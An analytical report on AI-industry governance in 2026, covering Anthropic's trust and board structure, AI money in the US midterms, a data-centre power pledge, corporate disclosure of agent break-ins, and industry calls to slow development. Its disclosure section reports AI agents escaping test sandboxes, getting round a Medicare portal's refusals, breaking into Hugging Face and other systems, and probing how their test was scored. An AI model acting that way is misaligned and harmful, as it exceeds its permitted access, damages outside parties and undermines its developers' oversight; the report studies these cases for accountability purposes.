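Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty protects directors who accept lower profit for the sake of safety, but it does much less to force them to, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors strike the balance. Someone harmed by an AI model could not use the duty against the company.

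Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Even so, Asianet Newsable reports that orders reached nearly seven times the number of shares available. Investors may have judged that safety and profit go together, or expected the balancing duty to cost them little.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Its trustees, whom Anthropic describes as financially disinterested, hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they also have no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the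 directors or replace them.

Even that power can go unused. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that shortly before the listing, the trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

In most other shareholder votes, Anthropic's seven founders have the final say, because they jointly hold one share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes however many shares the company sells to the public. Outside investors therefore can't force out the management for moving too slowly. But the founders themselves still have an interest in a higher share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million ordinary shares for each of them, including some stock options, worth about $20 billion per founder at the offering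 price.

Thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, as loops notes, so outsiders can't fully check how secure the trust's powers are.

There is no well-documented case of the trust blocking a release, a contract or a funding round. It may still have influence, because directors may avoid proposals they expect it to oppose. But the costly delays of 2026 came from Anthropic's managers, and the trust did not stop the company from withdrawing its general pledge to pause. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb observes that each step in loosening that pledge came at a higher valuation. This is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it sounds, because Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout, so any policy change would have fitted the pattern.

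At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of the commercial company, which is also a public benefit corporation. The nearest thing to a test of nonprofit control came in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had accused him of not being consistently candid and cited no particular product or deal, so this was not a clear attempt to overrule a commercial decision. But it showed that a board with full legal authority can lose to employees who can take their skills, and much of the company's value, to a competitor.

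### Do customers pay for safety?

Although the discussion so far assumes that safety costs money, some people in the industry believe that it earns money, because businesses won't give important work to a system they can't trust. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models' limits, made this argument to CBS News in 2025. He said that customers want a model that builds a business and earns a billion dollars, but don't want to find one day that it has locked them out of the company.

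Anthropic's growth fits this view. It has received better safety grades than its rivals. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each paid it at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Its founders also tell investors that their sense of mission helps attract talented staff. If they are right, a developer that neglects safety will lose customers and employees, so investors should want it to be careful.

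But much of the revenue comes from customers who use Claude to write code, and they may have chosen it because it does this well. Thezvi attributes the third quarter's weaker growth partly to users disliking some of Anthropic's models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions complaints about how long Anthropic keeps data from customers who use one of its models. So customers do seem to care about some kinds of safety, particularly when their own data is involved.

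Customers have less reason to pay for protecting other people. A bank suffers directly if an AI agent deletes its records, so it will pay for a model that doesn't. If the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, the bank would bear only a tiny part of the harm and might not know about the danger. Revenue probably gives developers an incentive to make models reliable and secure for their customers. It gives them much less incentive to keep their most expensive promises, such as holding back a profitable model because it might harm people who never bought it.

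## Campaign money, advertising and the pledge on electricity costs

Voters can elect politicians who will make safety rules requiring AI developers to protect people who aren't their customers, even if the customers won't pay for that protection. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, two rival networks of campaign groups, both funded largely by people and companies in the AI industry, spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence who would write those rules.

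### What the public fears

Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions.

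The worry was already widespread in both parties a year earlier. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety and data security even if that slowed the technology down.

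Gallup's result means more because the question mentioned a drawback. But the question combines safety with data security, so someone worried about leaked medical records counts the same as someone worried about an AI system nobody can control. The exit poll likewise combines AI with data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run the models.

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that voters do not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. This is compatible with the 56 percent, since a voter can call several issues a major factor but rank only one first. The newsletter also argues that anger about data centres comes more from electricity bills than from abstract fears. Developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they may not address what bothers many voters most,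 though these polls can't show how many voters that is.

### Two networks and their donors

A super PAC is a US campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, funds the super PACs Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of campaign money, lists $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Andreessen Horowitz owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it has no corporate ties to the network and has given it nothing, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*.

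Leading the Future often cites a total of $125 million, which it says it raised in the second half of 2025. NOTUS explains that this figure includes affiliated committees and nonprofits. Leading the Future's official report for the same months lists $50.3 million in receipts. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributes the $125 million to federal filings, but Citation Needed counts only $80.8 million for the network's super PACs over the whole election cycle. The $80.8 million figure fits better with the $34 million in cash that the network reported shortly before the election. If its super PACs had raised $125 million and spent the roughly $54 million that NDTV Profit reports, they would have had about $71 million left.

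The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs, including one for each party. The group said it had raised $80 million as of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, some of its staff |
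| Spending for or against candidates, from filings | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Total midterm spending in NDTV Profit | at least $54 million | more than $63 million (the group's own figure) |
| Largest sum on one candidate | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The filings for Public First, taken from Citation Needed's *Public First*, run only to late October, but later spending probably explains little of the gap between $23.3 million and $63 million. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* shows that the network's Republican arm had reported only about half a million dollars more by 1 December. Much of the rest may have paid for issue advertising, which the parent nonprofit can run without reporting it as spending on a candidate.

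### Anthropic's restricted gift

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action. It said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". Newspapers treated the donation as campaign money, and one ran the headline *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the money to influence federal elections. It disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer suggests that Public First benefited while the restriction was unknown, because politicians thought a very rich company would back them. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million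 and stated the restriction openly (Anthropic, 2026).

The restriction achieves less than it seems to, because Anthropic's gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. A nonprofit of this kind must generally keep election work below half of its spending. With only $40 million from other donors, it could spend a little under $20 million on elections. If Anthropic added $40 million for public education, total spending would double to $80 million, and the group could spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections. The gift could therefore double the group's campaign spending, even though none of Anthropic's money would pay for campaign advertisements.

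Individuals face no such restriction. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and he and other Anthropic employees together gave about $3.2 million.

### What the networks wanted and what they advertised

Leading the Future wants one federal framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt a March 2026 White House plan that would override state AI laws, as Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports. The network's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's transparency law for AI developers.

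Anthropic's February announcement said that Public First Action would work with politicians who oppose overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards, and who support export controls on AI chips and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July Anthropic considered transparency insufficient and wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. This is more than Anthropic now promises to do voluntarily, since it has withdrawn its general pledge to pause.

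Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also adapted their message on Donald Trump to their audience. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found both camps' wording very generic.

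Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded the company.

A group that wants lighter rules has an obvious reason to avoid AI, an unpopular subject. Public First often avoided it too, which is more surprising because most Americans agree with its position. Its strategists may have judged that other issues influence more votes, which fits the claim that voters consider AI a low priority. But Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* describes early Public First campaigns about one senator's work on children's online safety and another's support for chip export controls.

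Build American AI talked about AI mostly as a race with China. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar per supporter, on advertisements that collected their contact details, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The Insider, citing a Wired investigation, reports that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese progress in AI as a threat.

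### The primaries and the November results

Both networks concentrated on the primaries, in which each party picks its candidates. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

Bores lost his primary in June by about 39 percent to 35. The industry's money may have contributed, but Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives reasons for doubt. The winner, Micah Lasher, had endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Groups that favoured AI safety spent well over twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Some observers also thought the attacks had made Bores better known. Lasher promised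 in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit counted, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. It did badly with its riskier choices. It spent between $4 million and $5 million, depending on the count, on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Republicans it supported in competitive House races in North Carolina and Montana also lost. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both shaped major state AI laws.

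A candidate who wins with a network's help may still disagree with it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. This helps a network that wants to stop new federal rules, because a minority of senators can block them. But a federal law overriding state laws would normally need 60 votes too, and the state laws stay in force until one passes.

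### The companies' defence and the critics' reply

Companies have a reasonable case for taking part in politics. They know more about their models than most legislators do, and unions, churches and environmental groups all campaign for the laws they want. Anthropic says that the policies it supports would bring it more scrutiny, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would include Anthropic. Leading the Future (2025) says it wants a clear national framework that creates jobs and protects "users, families, and communities". Even Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him had drawn attention to AI.

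Critics object to the scale and secrecy of the spending. In Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center describes the donors as a very small group trying to make a very big splash. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Wired that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking a stand on AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Public First's parent also hides most of its donors. Some critics also suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would suit its own business. Such rules could help Anthropic even if they applied equally to its rivals, since it might already meet them.

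Advertisers can most credibly claim to inform the public when they argue openly about AI policy. The claim is weak when an advertisement praises a candidate's record on drug companies and doesn't mention AI, because it gives voters no argument about AI to weigh.

OpenAI's staff seem to have had more influence than the critics. After the Bores race, many employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

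### Paying for the power

Electricity bills had become a campaign issue before 2026. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes Democrats who won in November 2025 after demanding that companies pay more for the energy their data centres use. In March 2026 seven companies pledged at the White House to cover the power costs of their data centres.

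A data centre can raise a household's bill when its owner pays less than it costs to serve. The utility may have to build power lines, substations or power plants, and it recovers the cost from its customers. If households have to make up the whole shortfall, the effect on each is:

extra cost per household = (cost of serving the data centre − what the data centre pays) ÷ number of households

In a hypothetical case, a data centre costs $100 million a year to serve, its owner pays $70 million, and the utility's one million households split the rest equally. Each household pays an extra $30 a year. If the owner paid the full $100 million, households would pay nothing extra.

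The pledge protects households only if it covers the right costs for long enough. Utilities often pay for equipment over decades, so if a data centre closes after five years, other customers may have to pay the remaining debt unless the contract requires the owner to keep paying. A large new buyer can also push up the market price of electricity for everyone. If the price rose by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $50 more, even if the data centre had paid for all the wires and power it used.

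In most of the United States, state commissions decide how much utilities may charge and how to divide costs between types of customer. They can examine a utility's accounts and hear objections from consumer groups. A promise to the White House doesn't change a household's bill until it appears in the rates these commissions approve, or in a data centre's contract with its utility. The commissions already have the power to check much of whether companies keep that promise, while safety promises usually have no public body outside the company that can do the same.

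A bill is also much easier to measure than a small risk of catastrophe. Bills rise for other reasons, such as fuel prices and storm damage, so experts can still disagree about how much of an increase the data centres caused, but they have accounts to examine. If, for example, better safeguards halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of getting through five years without one would rise from about 90 percent to 95 percent. Five years without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome in both cases, so it would not show whether the safeguards had worked.

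The electricity pledge is easier to trust and easier to make than a promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company can estimate what the power will cost and budget for it, but it can't estimate the cost of holding back a model because it doesn't know which model it might have to give up or for how long.

### Whether pledges change opinion

Keeping the electricity pledge might calm the anger about bills without making people less worried about jobs or safety. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues tested corporate pledges about the environment, so they offer only indirect guidance. Participants in the Walmart experiment came to think the company was less likely to oppose a law. People might not draw that conclusion about an AI company if they knew its president was funding a campaign against state AI laws.

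The election provides some weaker evidence. Concern about AI grew during 2026 despite the pledge and the advertising, as AI-enabled hacks made the news and communities fought data centres. Concern might have grown even faster without the pledge, so this doesn't show that the pledge failed. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear opposing voters more than they fear the industry's money. If he is right, they will find it harder to accept a pledge, even one that the companies keep, as a substitute for a law.

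## What companies disclosed when their agents broke into outside systems

In some of the hacks in the news before the midterms, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without a human attacker, while their developers were testing or training them. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed several such intrusions in 2026. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a London law firm's summary of September's news, also lists Google and Meta among the companies that confirmed containment failures.

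All four companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would share information, but the promise set no deadline and didn't mention warning people whose computers a company's model had broken into. A company could stay silent for months without clearly breaking its promise, so how quickly the companies disclosed break-ins in 2026 was mostly their own choice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

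Hugging Face is an online library where AI researchers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR later studied the case and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

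Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were responsible until 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI published a notice the next day, but in the headline, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the two companies "partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who read only that could have thought OpenAI was helping the victim of somebody else's attack. Five weeks later, the company wrote more bluntly that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

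Hugging Face also published the first technical account. Fortune (2026) covered it on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI released its own. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. His reassurance was more credible than one from OpenAI would have been, because Hugging Face had little reason to excuse the company whose agent had attacked it.

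On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and the independent groups METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The agents had also reached other outside parties' systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack.

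The information-sharing promise was meant for warnings like these. If OpenAI had passed them on in May or June, other developers could have checked their own tests, and companies like Hugging Face could have watched for intruders. But OpenAI hadn't noticed the signs, so part of the failure was in its monitoring.

Despite its length, the outside investigation was narrow in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period included many of the key events, and its shortness probably made the investigation easier to finish within weeks. But it left out most of the time when OpenAI overlooked the warnings, so the main evidence about those weeks comes from the company itself.

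### The Medicare portal

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's digital intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks of AI agents, using the Hugging Face attack as its example. It did not know that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

That agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. On 18 June it visited a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal refused some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said the agent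 "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" and it found a way around the blocks.

The agent read public and non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Albanese called the breach unacceptable but its direct effects minor. The more serious problem for Australia was that a government system had a security hole its operators didn't know about, and that OpenAI knew about it for at least four weeks before they did.

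Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline that evening.

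OpenAI had easier ways to reach the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders. By then, OpenAI's security team had known for weeks about the break-in at a government agency. Marles's office heard about it only on 19 September, from a fellow minister's staff, so Altman apparently didn't mention it, and he may not have known about it.

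Australian officials also tried to control when the public found out. On 18 September, staff in the office of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did. The security chief of Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The next day, a representative of the minister suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute, which monitors and tests new models, had by then gone nine days without being told about the breach.

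Albanese announced the breach on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly.

### Where the time went

The Medicare delay has three parts:

days until the public knew = days to detect + days to tell the owner + days to publish

OpenAI took up to 55 days to detect the intrusion and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia, which makes 84 days from 18 June to 10 September. The government then took 13 days to tell the public, for a total of 97. (The 84 days combine an American date with an Australian one. By a single clock, the agent got in 83 days before OpenAI sent its email.)

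| Case | Intrusion | First public account | Days between | Who went public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | 97 | The Australian government |
| Anthropic, three organisations | In tests dating back to April | 30 July | 91 to 120, if the first was in April | Anthropic |

The Anthropic row comes from Anadolu Agency, which reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed these incidents itself, and most press coverage followed a day later. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

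Fladgate doesn't give dates for Google's or Meta's incidents, so those incidents can't be compared in the same way. It reports that in September OpenAI disclosed more cases, in which its agents gained unauthorised access to US government websites and leaked users' images onto other companies' sites.

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack within days because Hugging Face noticed it and disclosed it. Services Australia hadn't noticed its intruder, so it depended entirely on OpenAI to report the break-in. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing its agents' break-ins, but it waited until two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, when journalists and regulators were already asking questions. In the cases with known dates, no developer disclosed a break-in until a victim had brought the issue into the news.

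### Apologies and changes

Altman acknowledged problems with OpenAI's protocols when Albanese complained to him, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which cites the BBC. On 6 October, OpenAI admitted to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. These plain admissions did the company little harm, since the dates of the intrusion and the email were already public.

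OpenAI's search of its old training runs is better evidence that it took disclosure seriously. The search, which it began after the Hugging Face attack, found an intrusion that the victim had missed. OpenAI could probably have kept the intrusion secret. It told a foreign government even though doing so was bound to be embarrassing, but it did so late and through an unusual channel.

Its other reforms looked less convincing at first. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI (2026) promised tighter network protections, more monitoring of its agents and a centralised process for responding to incidents. By then it had known about the Medicare intrusion for at least two weeks and still hadn't told Australia. Fifteen days after the report, it sent the warning to a public mailbox. The new process would have needed time to start working, but OpenAI could have phoned the Australian government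 without it.

OpenAI also concluded in the report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. It had not applied those safeguards to the agents involved. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework helps to explain the gap, because it does not require safeguards for models below the Critical level until release, and both intrusions involved models that OpenAI had not released.

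A planned agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic might also miss such cases. Fladgate reports that the companies were negotiating a binding contract to stress-test each other's models, but only those already on sale. The tests could reveal flaws in products, but the contract would not let either company examine the other's internal experiments, where the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases escaped.

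Some companies made expensive changes. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted its external cyber evaluations, and it later began moving staff to safety work. These steps could make another break-in less likely, but they wouldn't make a company report one any sooner.

Anthropic, however, shared less with the British government. Fladgate reports that in September the company decided not to give Britain's AI Security Institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, a first for a major model. British testing is voluntary, but that same month Anthropic's chief executive called for outside evaluators with permanent access to AI companies.

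### The case for waiting

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything at once, one being that early accounts are often wrong. In July, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to their test. METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored, so the July report gave readers a slightly wrong picture of the problem.

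The Australian government's account also conflicts with later reporting. In September Marles said the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites appeared to have been "entirely normal". According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

OpenAI changed its account of the Hugging Face case several times. For example, it added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later clarified that its Astra model had not been involved. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections don't count against early reporting, as long as the company dates them and doesn't change its claims silently. Readers can then see what the company knew at each stage. A first statement can also be short. "Our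 agents got into your system on 18 June, and we are still checking what they saw" would have been accurate in August.

The other worry is that the announcement will help attackers. If OpenAI had published the flaw in the Medicare portal while the site was still running, criminals might have used it. Australia took the portal offline eight days before Albanese spoke about it.

But this argument applies only to telling the public. A private warning helps the owner fix the flaw without informing criminals. The portal stayed online during the 29 days or more in which OpenAI knew and Services Australia didn't, and anyone else who discovered the flaw could have exploited it. Services Australia, which knew its own system, confirmed the flaw four days after reading the email, which weakens any defence OpenAI might offer that it needed the time to verify what had happened.

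Companies also can't publicise every small failure, because the serious ones would then be hard to find. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. The companies could start by publishing those that affected somebody else's computers, and a break-in at a government agency should be among the first.

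By mid-September OpenAI had set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. According to an Australian official's summary of news reports in one of the tabled emails, it would take up to six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure and up to twelve for those needing a minor investigation. If the longer deadline had been in force and had started on 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, thirteen days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The deadlines are an improvement, but OpenAI still decides when an incident is ready for disclosure.

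### Australia's response

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review, led by the prime minister's department, and announced that it would regulate frontier AI companies by law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government called the breach unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. In September an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, had said that companies should report incidents promptly, fully and to the right place, and that OpenAI had done none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

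The harsh criticism of the disclosure came from the government. The review may have reached the same conclusion, but only its recommendations are public. Albanese suggested that the rest was withheld for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Marles cited the unpublished report as proof that Australia's cyber defences were "really good" and that the public should have great confidence in them. He may be right, but he was asking people to trust a document they couldn't read, as AI companies do when they vouch for their own internal tests.

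The recommendations are cautious. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. Other recommendations concern the government's own weaknesses, such as how many of its systems anyone can reach from the internet.

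The review also proposed considering a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model behaves harmfully and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Existing law may not fit such cases well, because it usually depends on what a person intended, and OpenAI says it never authorised the break-in. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, though several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution.

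The government's own plan goes further. It would require frontier AI companies to:

- keep up security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish a safety and security framework
- adapt when the standards change

A new regulator could impose significant penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government expects to introduce the law in parliament in 2027.

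Several of these duties resemble promises the companies have made since 2023, but a public body would check compliance and could punish a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. A common rule would help them in one way, because a company that discloses a break-in voluntarily looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet.

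A strict rule could also make companies more secretive if they fear that their reports will be used to punish them. The review's fourth recommendation is therefore that the government explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement doesn't mention such protections. The protections would be most useful for near misses, which outsiders are unlikely to discover. But if they also covered the failure that caused an incident, a company might escape a penalty for carelessness by reporting the incident quickly.

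The government has yet to define an incident, specify how quickly companies must report one to meet the "rapidly" standard, or decide when the reporting period begins. If the law gave companies three days from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier than it did. The weeks before OpenAI noticed the intrusion would not have counted towards the deadline, and a company that never searched its old training runs would have had nothing to report. Requiring companies to monitor agents during training would close that gap, and the planned rule on security controls could include this requirement.

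## The 2026 calls to slow AI development together

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry had to slow down now. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (by then also called SpaceXAI) publicly agreed with him the same day. All four companies make money from new models, so slowing down should reduce their income.

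A company risks losing far fewer customers by slowing down with its rivals than by slowing down alone, because customers can't switch to a better model if every developer is waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Each company also has reason to fear an accident at another, since it could damage the reputation of them all. Leading companies may have a less flattering motive too, because limits they help to design could hold back challengers. An executive can have all of these motives, and public statements don't reveal which matters most.

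Both OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the subject in June. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and planned to study how a credible slowdown could work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but it also lets a company continue development at full speed until a government acts.

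### The employees' letter

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist among its signatories. A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

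*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so a company could endorse the letter without changing its plans, and only the government had a new task.

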